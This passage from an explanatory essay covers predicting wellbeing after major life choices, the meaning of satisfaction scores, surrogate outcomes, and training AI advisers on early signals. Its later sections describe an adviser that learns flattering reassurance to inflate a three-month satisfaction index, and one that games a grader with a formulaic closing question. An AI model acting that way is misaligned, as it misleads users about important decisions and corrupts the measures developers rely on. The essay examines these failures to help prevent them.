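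A forecast of life satisfaction that scored 0.03 would reduce the typical error from 1.55 points to about 1.53. A few outcomes were far more predictable. Forecasts of household income scored 0.53, which would cut the typical error by nearly a third, and forecasts of height scored 0.62. Outcomes for parents were easier to predict than outcomes for teenagers, with median scores of 0.11 and 0.02, so the nurse's future may be somewhat easier to predict than a nine-year-old's. Cantrell and colleagues also note that other kinds of data and newer methods might do better.

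Levitt's survey gives a rough idea of how well earlier happiness predicts later happiness in adults facing a big decision. Their happiness ratings at two months and six months had a correlation of 0.465, so the first rating explained about 22% of the variance in the second, only four months later.

### Why the predictions fall short

Predictions could fail because researchers lack the right information, their methods are weak, or life depends heavily on chance. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*. In their contest, 147 researchers predicted which Dutch adults would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One set of models learned from a survey of about a thousand people, and another from government records on four million.

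The best model based on survey data identified 66% of the people who went on to have a child, and 91% of the people it predicted would have a child did. The best model based on government records identified 64%, but only 55% of the people it predicted would have a child did. The gap narrowed when Sivak and colleagues adjusted for births being more common in the survey, but the far larger government dataset never produced better predictions.

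The survey's advantage came largely from asking people whether they intended to have children. The best survey model scored 0.76 on F1, which combines the two percentages and has a maximum of 1. A model that used only people's stated intentions scored 0.64, and most of the contest's entries did no better.

More advanced methods didn't help much. A language model trained on people's life histories scored 0.57 on the government records, slightly below the 0.59 of a standard method based on decision trees. Adding more people to the data made little difference beyond about 100,000.

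Chance explained part of the shortfall. Sivak and colleagues simulated the luck involved in conception, miscarriage and failed contraception, and estimated that the highest score any survey model could reach was between 0.86 and 0.94. The best real model still scored well below this, so either useful information was missing or other kinds of luck mattered. The nurse's career would also depend on luck, such as which school has a vacancy in June and whether its head teacher stays.

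Language models have done better at predicting the order of events. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained one on the histories of about 65,000 members of the German panel, written out as sentences. Given part of a person's history, the model correctly predicted the next recorded event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best conventional method. It correctly predicted both the event and the person's age 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%.

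This is progress, especially on timing. But many life events follow a standard order, so a model can score well by learning that military service ends after it starts or that a qualification follows an apprenticeship. Liu and colleagues also suggest using the model to explore what-if questions. A developer could have it continue the nurse's life with and without a teaching course. But the model would have learned from people who chose whether to retrain, so comparing the two stories wouldn't isolate the effect of retraining.

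Predicting that someone will become a teacher is different from predicting that she will be glad she did. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) describes an experiment closer to the second kind of prediction, in which four language models estimated the life satisfaction of people in 64 countries from their other survey answers. But the models estimated people's satisfaction at the time of the survey, not years later.

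### What an adviser could tell the nurse

An adviser could tell the nurse that, on average, satisfaction often returns to about its earlier level within a few years of a major event, but long unemployment is an exception. This is a practical reason for her to check, before she gives notice, how many teaching posts there are near her home and whether her hospital would take her back. The adviser should add that the evidence comes from people who lost their jobs, not from nurses who retrained.

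An AI adviser could tell someone who is torn about a major change that being undecided is not in itself a reason to avoid it. In one experiment, undecided people who were nudged towards an important change by a coin toss were happier six months later. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, though, and the result for going back to school was inconclusive.

A nurse might ask an AI adviser whether to retrain as a teacher. If the adviser had good records of similar nurses, it could tell her how many of those who retrained were satisfied five years later, how many of those who stayed were, and how widely the answers varied. It should not turn these facts about a group into a personal probability that she would be happy as a teacher, because nobody has shown that they can calculate one. Some philosophers also doubt that other people's reports can settle a choice that may change what she values,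 and a satisfaction score may leave out things she cares about.

The adviser can be more definite about money, since household income was one of the most predictable outcomes in the American data and the nurse's lost pay during the course is easy to calculate. It should also ask her what she intends to do and why. In the Dutch contest, a few questions about people's plans were more useful than government records on millions of people, and the nurse can answer such questions in the same conversation.

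## Whether a wellbeing score measures what a person values

Most of the long-running evidence about major choices relies on a single number, a person's life satisfaction score. A developer could train an adviser to raise that score, but this would serve people well only if the score reflected what they want from their lives. People may care about things other than their own satisfaction, and someone who answers 7 at age 34 may not mean the same thing by a 7 at 39.

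Suppose the nurse has three options. She can stay on the ward, move to a clinic that opens only in the daytime, or retrain as a teacher. Four common ideas of what makes a life go well could rank these differently:

- Experienced wellbeing (how she feels from moment to moment) would put the clinic first, because she would sleep properly and have calm days.
- Life satisfaction (her overall rating of her life) would put teaching first if she were proud of it, even if many of the days were exhausting.
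- Preference satisfaction is how far she gets what she wants, whether or not it makes her feel good. If she most wants to own her house outright by 45, and only night-shift pay makes that possible, the ward comes first.
- Objective goods are things such as health, knowledge, friendship and achievement, which some philosophers think improve a life whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. A list that puts health first would rank the ward last because of the nights, while one that puts achievement first might favour it, because she has twelve years of skill there.

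Surveys can measure the first two fairly directly. To measure preference satisfaction, someone has to find out what she wants. To measure objective goods, someone has to list those goods, which again raises the question of who decides for her.

### Choosing against expected happiness

These differences would matter little in practice if people nearly always wanted what would make them happiest. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested this with patients in a Denver waiting room, a national telephone sample and students at Cornell University, 2,699 people in all. Participants considered pairs of options, such as a job with more sleep and a job with more pay, and said which they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied.

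On average, students chose the option they expected to make them happier 83% of the time. When the choice was between a free slice of apple or orange, only 5% of those who expected a difference in happiness chose the fruit they thought would make them less happy. Choices and expected happiness matched less often on decisions that students considered important. In the case closest to the nurse's, Benjamin and colleagues asked students to choose between a fascinating summer internship that would not advance their career and a boring one that would help them get a job. About 62% expected to be happier in the fascinating internship, but more than half of those chose the boring one.

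The students also compared the options on 11 other aspects of life. Across all the scenarios, sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status best explained the choices that expected happiness did not. Expected happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in choices, and adding the 11 aspects raised this only to 41%, so happiness was still by far the best single predictor. For the internships, however, the share rose from 24% to 37%. A one-point advantage in all three of family happiness, purpose and status was associated with twice as large a shift in choice as a one-point advantage in the student's own happiness.

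Some of these choices could be mistakes. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, people were more likely to choose that option than to expect it to make them happier. Some psychologists think people give too much weight to things they can count, such as salary, and too little to how they will feel. But only 7% of the students said that choosing against their expected happiness had been a mistake, although 23% thought they might regret it.

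An adviser would need to know which explanation applies, and could find out only by asking the nurse. If she would stay on the ward because she overestimates what the pay will do for her, the adviser should point that out. If she would stay because the money supports her parents, a higher happiness score elsewhere is no reason to move.

The choices were hypothetical, and asking the same person both questions seems to have exaggerated the gap. When different people answered each question, the average gap fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points. In Denver, people chose the option they expected to make them less satisfied with their lives 11% of the time, and the one they expected to make them less happy 17% of the time, so life satisfaction may be the better proxy for what people value.

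### When people use the scale differently

A score can also mislead because people change how they use the scale. The nurse might rate her life 7 at 34 and 7 again at 39. She may feel no better because she has adapted to her new life, or she may feel much better but rate more strictly because she now knows how good a working day can be.

Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, write the relationship between the feeling and the score as:

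LS = (h − k) / d

- LS is the life satisfaction a person reports.
- h is how satisfied they are, measured on the scale as they used it in the first survey.
- k is how far the bottom of their scale, the worst life they think possible, has moved up since then.
- d is how much the distance between the worst and best possible lives has stretched.

At the first survey, k is 0 and d is 1, so the score equals the feeling. Suppose a person's satisfaction is later 8 on that original scale. If their scale has stretched by a tenth, they report 7.3. If it has instead moved up by two points, they report 6.

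Researchers can't observe h, k or d directly, so Prati and Senik also use people's ratings of their own past. Suppose the nurse rated her life a 7 at both 34 and 39, but at 39 she rates her life at 34 as a 5. If her whole scale moved up, it moved by two points, and her 7 today is worth 9 on her old scale. If the bottom stayed put and the scale stretched, it stretched by a factor of 7/5, and her 7 is worth 9.8. Either way she has gained at least two points, though her raw scores are the same.

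The correction makes average wellbeing in American surveys from the 1950s to the early 2000s rise roughly in step with national income, whereas the raw scores stay flat. In panel data, it makes the estimated effect of having a child on wellbeing positive. An adviser relying on raw scores might therefore be too pessimistic when advising prospective parents.

The correction depends heavily on memory. Prati and Senik allow for memory errors but assume they are the same on average however far back people look. They also accept that nobody has definitively separated a stricter scale from real adaptation, and they calculate what follows if the scale has changed. The economist Richard Easterlin proposed a different explanation for the low ratings people give their past. He thought that people judge their old circumstances by what they want now, rather than recalling how they felt. The nurse may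 have forgotten how content she was on the ward and be rating the night shifts as a teacher would. Her 5 would then reflect her present standards more than her life at 34.

Other evidence suggests the problem is smaller. Kaiser, in *Using Memories to Assess the Intrapersonal Comparability of Wellbeing Reports*, applied a related correction to British panel data. Unemployment and widowhood had particularly strong effects on how people used the scale, but these shifts were generally too small to change whether an event appeared to help or harm. It is therefore safer to draw conclusions about the direction of an event's effect than about its size.

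Comparing one person's score with another's needs a different correction. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues gave about 3,350 people calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everyone. Any differences in the ratings therefore reflect how people use the scale, and these differences were substantial. A developer could add such questions to a follow-up survey. The developer could also ask the nurse, at 39, to rate her life at 34, and keep both that answer and her original one.

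### Why patients rate their lives higher than the public expects

The meaning of a score matters most in health, where patients and the public often rate the same condition differently. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) cites a 1978 study in which dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* cites interviews with 153 disabled people, in which 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities reported a good or excellent quality of life.

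Suppose a man with bowel disease asks an adviser whether to have an operation that would leave him with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. *Are They Really That Happy?*, by Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, reports a survey in which members of the public rated life with a colostomy at about 38 out of 100 on average, and a bad marriage at 43. If people who have a colostomy rate it much higher, the adviser's answer should depend on why they do.

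Patients may really have adapted and feel better than outsiders imagine. The adviser should then warn him that he is probably overestimating how miserable he would be, because that mistake could make him too reluctant to have an operation he needs. Or patients may have changed how they use the scale, and call a life "70 out of 100" that he would call 50. The adviser should then set the scores aside and describe ordinary days, including sleep, work, pain and travel. Or patients may have changed what they value, for instance by caring less about sport and more about their faith. The adviser should then tell him what people in his position came to care about. His life might be good by standards he doesn't yet hold, and how much those standards should count today is a separate question.

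People can also adapt by changing what they value. Lacey and colleagues point out that a woman who comes to value physical activity less and spiritual life more may truly become happier. Her higher score would be an illusion only if she had changed how she used the rating scale.

To test for real adaptation, Riis and colleagues gave 49 dialysis patients and 49 matched healthy people handheld computers that asked about their current mood at random times for a week. On a scale from −2 to 2, patients averaged 0.70 and healthy people 0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Healthy people who imagined being on dialysis expected to feel worse than the patients did. But only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, and the study was too small to rule out a modest difference. The patients might also have used the mood scale differently from the healthy people.

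Lacey and colleagues used rankings to test whether patients use the rating scale differently from other people. They asked 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither to rate 25 conditions, from dandruff to paralysis. If patients merely used higher numbers, they would rate everything higher and leave the order unchanged. Instead, patients ranked their own disease higher among the 25 than other people did, and showed no sign of using the scale differently for the rest. This is good evidence that a changed scale isn't the main explanation, but it doesn't distinguish real adaptation from changed values.

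People may change how they use a scale after a serious injury. Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout (2013), in *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, followed 44 Dutch patients with spinal cord injuries. Shortly before leaving rehabilitation, the patients rated their health on a line from death (0) to perfect health (1), and the average was 0.67. Months later, they recalled their health in that period as 0.59 on average. They also answered a time trade-off question, about how many years of life they would give up for perfect health. Someone with 20 years left who would accept 14 healthy years instead scores 14/20, or 0.7. A year is harder to reinterpret than a mark on a line, and on this measure the average recollection was 0.61, close to the original 0.62. However, individual patients' recollections were less accurate than on the line, so the method suits groups better than one person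 seeking advice.

At the last interview, the patients' trade-off scores averaged 0.69, which means they would have given up nearly a third of their remaining years for perfect health. A mood score would not show this, because people can live reasonably happily with a disability and still badly want to be rid of it. An adviser that looked only at happiness might tell the man with bowel disease that his health hardly matters.

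Some researchers doubt that people answer these questions by weighing good against bad. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the progressive nerve disease ALS who might need a feeding tube, argues that these patients report the good things they still experience and treat their disabilities as given. If so, a high rating shows that a good life with the condition is possible, but it doesn't show how much the condition takes away.

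### Wants that shrink to fit

The idea that people may stop wanting what they can't have has a longer history in philosophy. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He called a want an adaptive preference if it has changed because an option is out of reach, without the person choosing or noticing the change. This differs from learning, in which the person finds out something about the option, and from deliberately training oneself to want less.

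Suppose three colleges turn the nurse down, and she comes to think that teaching is for people who couldn't cope with real work. If a fourth college offers her a place and her enthusiasm returns, her contempt was sour grapes. If she had taught for a term and hated it, the offer wouldn't change her mind. Elster used this kind of reversal to distinguish sour grapes from a preference changed by experience. Before the fourth college's offer, she might rate her life 8, and an adviser trained on satisfaction scores couldn't distinguish her from a nurse who never wanted to teach.

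Elster's account is a good reason not to treat satisfaction as proof that someone has what they need, but it is easy to misuse. If a deaf woman says that her life is good and a critic replies that she has merely adapted, nothing she says could count as evidence. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who argues that disability is a way of being different that does not in itself make someone worse off, objects that such critics assume disability is bad and then use that assumption to discount the people best placed to know. The critics may also know little about disability. *Adaptation and illness severity* describes the majority's failure to understand the perspective of people living with disability as a central point in this debate.

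Non-disabled people's wants also fit what is available to them, and few people think this discredits everything they say about their lives. Applying Elster's idea fairly therefore requires evidence about how a particular preference arose, such as a string of rejections followed by a sudden loss of interest. An adviser should not infer that a preference is adaptive just because it seems strange to most people. The spinal patients' trade-offs also count against dismissing everything disabled people say about their lives, since people who would give up years of life for perfect health still want it.

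### Asking people what they value

An adviser could ask people about their values directly instead of inferring them from a score. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) was an early attempt to do this with language models. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, it defines values as criteria people use in choosing that matter to them for more than practical reasons. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Being open is only a practical requirement, but wanting intimacy reflects something the person cares about.

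Values in this sense show up in choices, so an interviewer can look for them in a person's past choices. If a chatbot asked the nurse to "list your values", she might say "family" and "honesty", which wouldn't help her much in choosing a job. If it asked about a shift she was proud of, she might describe sitting with a frightened man's wife. The chatbot could then suggest that she values being with one person at a bad moment, and she could correct it if that was wrong.

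Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about what should guide an AI system's answers to three divisive questions, including one about abortion. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and many said they had a clearer idea of what mattered to them afterward. These results are encouraging, but they show only immediate approval. Nobody checked whether the descriptions of participants' values matched their later decisions. The method was also meant to combine many people's values into guidance for one model, not to advise one person about her own life.

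*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) compared values inferred by a model with people's own answers. Twenty people in their twenties chatted casually with an AI companion over several weeks. They also completed a standard 57-item questionnaire covering 19 values, such as security, tradition and self-direction. A model then answered the same questionnaire on each person's behalf, using only the chats. Participants saw both sets of results as charts, without being told which was which. Fifteen preferred the chart based on their own answers, and five preferred the model's.

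The model's answers were moderately accurate. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had a correlation of about 0.58 with people's own scores for each value, and that 63.6% were within one point. Much of that agreement could be chance, because two people picking at random on the questionnaire's six-point scale would be within one point of each other 44% of the time. The model also tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition.

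Participants' own answers are an imperfect standard. Among those who preferred the model's chart, one realised she had misread some of the questions, and another, who is Korean, said she would "always pick something in the middle", which she put down to Korean habits of answering surveys. But some participants found the model's reasoning so persuasive that they immediately changed their view of themselves. Their agreement is poor evidence that the model was right, because reading its reasoning may have led them to adopt the values it described.

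The study had only 20 participants, all young and recruited through the researchers' own networks, so it can't show how well such inference would work for a 34-year-old nurse. She might also tell a chatbot mostly about whatever was bothering her that week. From a month of complaints about night shifts, a model could infer that she values comfort above all, and miss her pride in the work because she never thought to mention it.

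Both methods can reveal things that a satisfaction score leaves out, such as purpose or what she owes her family, and show where her aims conflict. But neither can show how she would respond to a life she has not lived. The questionnaire is based on a theory that broad values stay fairly stable through life, so if she values caring for others at 34, she may well do so at 39. But she could care for others on the ward, in the clinic or in a classroom, and her past doesn't show whether teaching children would mean as much to her as caring for patients.

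People who have made the move can provide some of the information missing from her own history. In the study by Klingefjord and colleagues, participants judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation. Values described by women who had themselves sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled these women experts. An adviser could tell the nurse what former nurses came to value in teaching and ask whether any of it appeals to her. Her answer would still be a guess, but it would give her something to look for during the week of observation that Reply B suggested, such as how often a teacher gets ten quiet minutes with one unhappy child.

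## Predicting long-term outcomes from early signs

A week observing in a school would give the nurse some early signs of whether teaching might suit her. Similarly, if a measurement taken after three months reliably predicted how people would fare after five years, developers could train an adviser on it and skip most of the wait. Researchers call such an early measurement a surrogate outcome. Cancer researchers use one when they judge a drug by whether it shrinks tumours, before they know whether patients live longer.

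A surrogate has to predict both the later outcome and how an action will change it. Many measurements that predict the outcome well don't predict the action's effect on it.

### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate must satisfy. In symbols:

W ⊥ Y | S, X

- W is the treatment, for example whether a person got a new version of an adviser or the old one.
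- Y is the later outcome, such as life satisfaction after five years.
- S is the surrogate, such as satisfaction with the decision after three months.
- X is what researchers knew about the person beforehand.
- ⊥ means "is independent of", and | means "given".

This condition means that once researchers know a person's surrogate score and background, knowing which treatment the person got doesn't help them predict the later outcome. Suppose some nurses with similar backgrounds all rate their decision 7 out of 10 at three months. If the condition holds, those who used the new adviser will on average be as satisfied at five years as those who used the old one, because the 7 already reflects the adviser's full effect on their later satisfaction.

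The condition fails if the treatment also affects the outcome in ways that bypass the surrogate. Smaller classes, for instance, may raise children's later earnings by building social skills that test scores don't measure. The condition also fails if something unmeasured influences both the surrogate and the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that such a hidden cause can bias the estimate even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, and that ignoring it makes long-term effects look too large.

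### The heart drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

The classic failure of an early sign to predict a long-term outcome comes from heart medicine. Heart attack survivors who have many extra, early heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these beats, so doctors had good reason to hope the drugs would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1987. The researchers first tried patients on one of three drugs. Of the first 2,309 patients, 1,727 had their extra beats suppressed and were then randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%).

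The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch's summary of the final analysis reports 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the researchers continued with the third drug, moricizine, and tried to enrol patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias. According to Veeva's registry entry, they ended that part early too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

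The earlier observation that patients with more extra beats died more often was correct. If the beats had been only a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would have had no effect. But the drugs harmed patients, so they must have done so in a way that the count of extra beats didn't capture. The drugs had worked in every patient who entered the comparison, judged by the surrogate alone.

### The surrogate index

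A treatment may work through several routes, so one surrogate is often too few. The economists Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a single prediction of the later outcome. They need two sets of data. The first comes from an experiment, where researchers know who got the treatment and how people were doing early on, but the later outcome hasn't happened yet. The second is older and contains early and later outcomes, with no record of the treatment. The method has three steps:

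1. In the older data, fit a model that predicts the later outcome from the early ones and people's backgrounds.
2. Use the model to predict the later outcome of each person in the experiment. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treatment group's.

In the simplest version, the estimated long-term effect is a weighted sum:

effect = γ₁τ₁ + γ₂τ₂ + …

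Each τ is the treatment's effect on one early outcome, and each γ is that outcome's weight in the older data. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3, and each maths point is associated with $100 a year more in later earnings and each reading point with $50. The estimated effect on earnings is then 5 × $100 + 3 × $50 = $650 a year.

This is right only under three assumptions. Treatment in the experiment must be as good as random after researchers account for people's backgrounds. The surrogates together must meet Prentice's condition. The two sets of data must also be comparable, meaning that people with the same early outcomes and backgrounds have the same later outcomes on average in both. Random assignment can secure the first assumption, but researchers can't check the other two from these data because they don't have both the treatment and the later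 outcome for any one person.

Athey and colleagues therefore tried the method on an old experiment with known long-term results. In the late 1980s, a California programme called GAIN helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, researchers randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, then tracked their employment for nine years, or 36 quarters. Over those years, the programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues hid Riverside's long-term results and tried to estimate this figure from the early results, using records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as the older data.

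| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Nine-year effect predicted by the index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, anyone who assumed the early gain would last would have predicted 11.7 points, nearly double the true effect. The index gave an estimate within 0.3 points of the true effect, more than seven years before the long-term results were available.

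This is an impressive result, but the task was easier than it looks because the outcome was average employment over all 36 quarters, and the first six quarters were already a sixth of that. Also, nobody could have known that six quarters were enough, and three too few, without already having the nine-year figure.

With the full records, Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions. Among people with the same six-quarter history, those in the programme did only 0.4 points better than the others, which is consistent with Prentice's condition. The comparability assumption failed, though Riverside differed from the other places by only about one point. Without Prentice's condition, the six-quarter data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point loss to a 12.4-point gain. The index's precision therefore came almost entirely from an assumption that researchers would normally have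 to accept without testing.

Athey and colleagues would like researchers to build a public library of indices that have matched long-term results, so later studies can reuse them. An entry for career advice would need records of people who got different advice and then answered surveys for years.

### When reassurance raises the score

An invented example shows how an index can mislead a developer. In past data, each extra point of satisfaction with a decision at three months is associated with 0.4 extra points of life satisfaction at five years. A developer tests a more reassuring adviser. It tells the nurse that she has been brave and that everybody finds the first term hard, and her three-month rating rises by one point. Using the index, the developer credits the adviser with 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 points of life satisfaction, about as much as women in the German panel gained in their first year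 of marriage.

Suppose satisfied people did better in the past because their jobs suited them. A good fit raised their satisfaction at both three months and five years. Reassurance raises the three-month rating without improving the fit.

| Nurse | Fit with the job | Rating at three months | Predicted life satisfaction | Actual life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice, moderate fit | 6 | 6 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
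| Reassuring advice, moderate fit | 6 | 7 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| Plain advice, good fit | 7 | 7 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

The adviser gets credit for a 0.4-point improvement that it didn't produce. Prentice's condition fails here. If two nurses both rate their decision 7, the reassured one ends up 0.4 points lower, so knowing who got the reassurance helps predict the later outcome. Comparability fails as a result, because a 7 no longer predicts the same outcome as it did in the older data, when nobody was getting this kind of reassurance.

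The true effect could also be negative. If the nurse is at a bad school and reassurance keeps her there for two more years, the reassurance raises her early rating but lowers her later satisfaction. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox.

Using more measurements makes such mistakes less likely. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict purchases. Clickbait raises clicks without making anyone want the product, but the advertiser is more likely to notice this if they also record how long people stay on the website. For the nurse, a developer could add her sick days, her hours of evening work and whether she is looking at job advertisements. Reassurance would probably change these less than it changes what she says about her decision. Statistical corrections for hidden causes also exist, such as the one in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*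 (2026), but they require further assumptions.

### Why training on an index is riskier than evaluating with it

A developer can use the same index to check a finished adviser or to train a new one, but training is much more likely to make the index unreliable. Suppose there are 100 ways to change the adviser's replies. Ninety of them, such as suggesting a school visit, improve people's fit with their jobs by 0.2 points, which raises the three-month rating by the same amount. The other ten are forms of reassurance, which raise the rating by a full point and have no other effect.

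If the developer picks one change at random and evaluates it, the benefit estimated from the index will on average be 0.11 points of life satisfaction, when the true figure is 0.07. The change was still worth making despite the overestimate. But training pushes the adviser towards whatever scores highest, not towards a random change. Here that is reassurance, which has an estimated benefit of 0.4 points and a true benefit of zero. Approval and good advice differed in the same way in the earlier example of flattery, but here there is also a three-month delay.

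*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities discussed this problem, which one participant called "metric gaming". A team might find that people who are active seven days after a change tend to be active after 60 days. The team could then raise the seven-day figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but the figure would no longer predict activity at 60 days. Most participants thought that an index works well only for the kinds of changes it was built from. Training an adviser tends to produce new kinds of changes.

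Some evidence supports the other side. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to train a rule for choosing which customers to target, with the goal of maximizing revenue over 18 months. The rule did well, whereas one trained on the first six months' revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues note that the comparison with a rule trained on the true 18-month revenue had little statistical power. A targeting rule also has far fewer ways than an adviser to raise its score without improving the long-term outcome, because it only decides who gets an offer, while an adviser writes its own replies.

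### What recommender systems learned

Companies that recommend videos and posts have years of experience in training on early signs. In 2012 YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and switched to a mixture of clicks and watch time. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that clicks fell at first, but retention, meaning how many users keep coming back, rose in the long run. Other companies have seen early and late results point in opposite directions:

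| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality measures from its ranking for a random group | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after one month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent on the site | More time spent after a year |
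| Bing deliberately showed worse search results | More effort spent refining searches | Fewer return visits |

Such reversals seem to be rare. Most participants in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues thought published work exaggerates them because they make better stories. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) found that at Netflix, an index built from early data led to the same statistical conclusion as the two-month result about 95% of the time. But most of those tests showed no significant effect, which makes agreement easier. Of the changes Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also passed when judged by the two-month result. The index missed about a third of the changes that passed by that result.

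For advice, the exceptions matter more than the average. According to Sigerson and colleagues, reversals cluster in changes to content quality, in pricing, and in games that pressure players to spend money. Flattering advice is much like clickbait, so it probably belongs with the changes in quality. Netflix also counted two months as "long-term". The platforms' experts found that a short-run version of the outcome itself is often hard to improve on as a surrogate, but it works poorly for rare, one-off events such as travel bookings, and career changes are even rarer.

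*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, a site for saving and sharing images, chooses its early signs of long-term engagement. The researchers looked at people who had been using the site at most one day a week and asked which behaviours preceded a move to at least three days a week. Some behaviours, such as clicking on many images, seemed to predict the move, but the association turned negative once the researchers allowed for how much each person had been shown. Saving images and exploring a topic in depth stayed positive, so Pinterest began rewarding its ranking models for producing them. Part of this evidence was, in the researchers' words, "observational rather than causal", but they then tested the new rewards in randomised experiments, and retention rose. Imperfect data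 can therefore be enough to choose an early sign, if someone checks afterwards that training on it had the intended effect.

Platforms have also asked users directly, with questions like "Is this post worth your time?" Few people answer, so companies train models to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that the correlation between predicted and actual answers is typically about 0.2, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation. Questions about general wellbeing are even harder to use. Changes to ranking usually shift wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations, and Facebook found no difference in a survey of 100,000 people six months after a major change. One platform concluded that "a narrow scope works". For example, companies can reduce how often strangers contact teenagers, even if they can't detect any change in teenagers'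 wellbeing.

Even when training improves retention, it may not improve what users value. Denton and colleagues object that retention is a platform-centred measure. Wang and colleagues, for example, call their goal "long-term user value" but measure it by whether people come back. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

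Retention corrects some of the faults of clicks, since people eventually tire of clickbait and leave. But this works only when users can find out for themselves that a service is bad and have an alternative. The nurse can't discover within a year that an assistant talked her into the wrong career.

### Three signals for training an adviser

Anderson and colleagues propose three training signals based on more than the next reply. They give the example of someone who keeps asking an assistant about a love interest's ambiguous messages. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it over several weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. A judge who rates one reply at a time would never mark the answer down.

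The easiest signal to collect is a score for how well each reply shows features that psychologists link to wellbeing. A grader might check whether the reply helps the user live with uncertainty, invites them to consider someone else's perspective, and offers support without endorsing everything they say. This needs only transcripts and a scoring guide, so a developer could start right away. Reply B would score higher than Reply A because it asks the nurse what she wants to get away from instead of praising her.

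These markers are surrogates, as extra heartbeats were, and Anderson and colleagues accept that researchers still have to validate them against outcomes that matter. Much of the work they cite concerns people's own habits, such as how readily they take another perspective, and a reply that invites someone to do this may not change the habit. To validate a marker, a developer would have to randomly assign people to advisers that differ in it and follow those people up, then repeat the trial with an adviser trained on the marker. The second trial is needed because the trained adviser may have learned to end every reply with "How might your husband see this?", which would still earn a high score from the grader after the nurse had stopped reading it.

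A model can also read an unfinished conversation and predict how things will eventually turn out, though this takes more resources. Suppose it gives the nurse a 50% chance of a good outcome after her first message, 60% after the assistant suggests a week in a school, and 70% after she agrees to go. Each step earns a reward equal to the change in the prediction, 0.10 both times, so the assistant gets feedback on each reply without waiting years.

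Potential-based shaping keeps the assistant from gaining reward by inflating these predictions. When the real outcome arrives, training subtracts the last prediction and adds 1 if the outcome was good or 0 if it was bad. With a good outcome, the total is 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.70 + 1 = 0.50, which is the outcome minus the starting prediction, because the predictions in between cancel out. They speed up learning without changing which behaviour gets the most reward in the end.

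This protection only works if the developer waits for the real outcome. Otherwise the total is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, and the assistant can raise it by steering conversations towards whatever the model scores highly. Training with the model is then the same as training on any other surrogate index. Anderson and colleagues themselves say that shaping helps with assigning credit, but that someone still has to specify the long-term goal.

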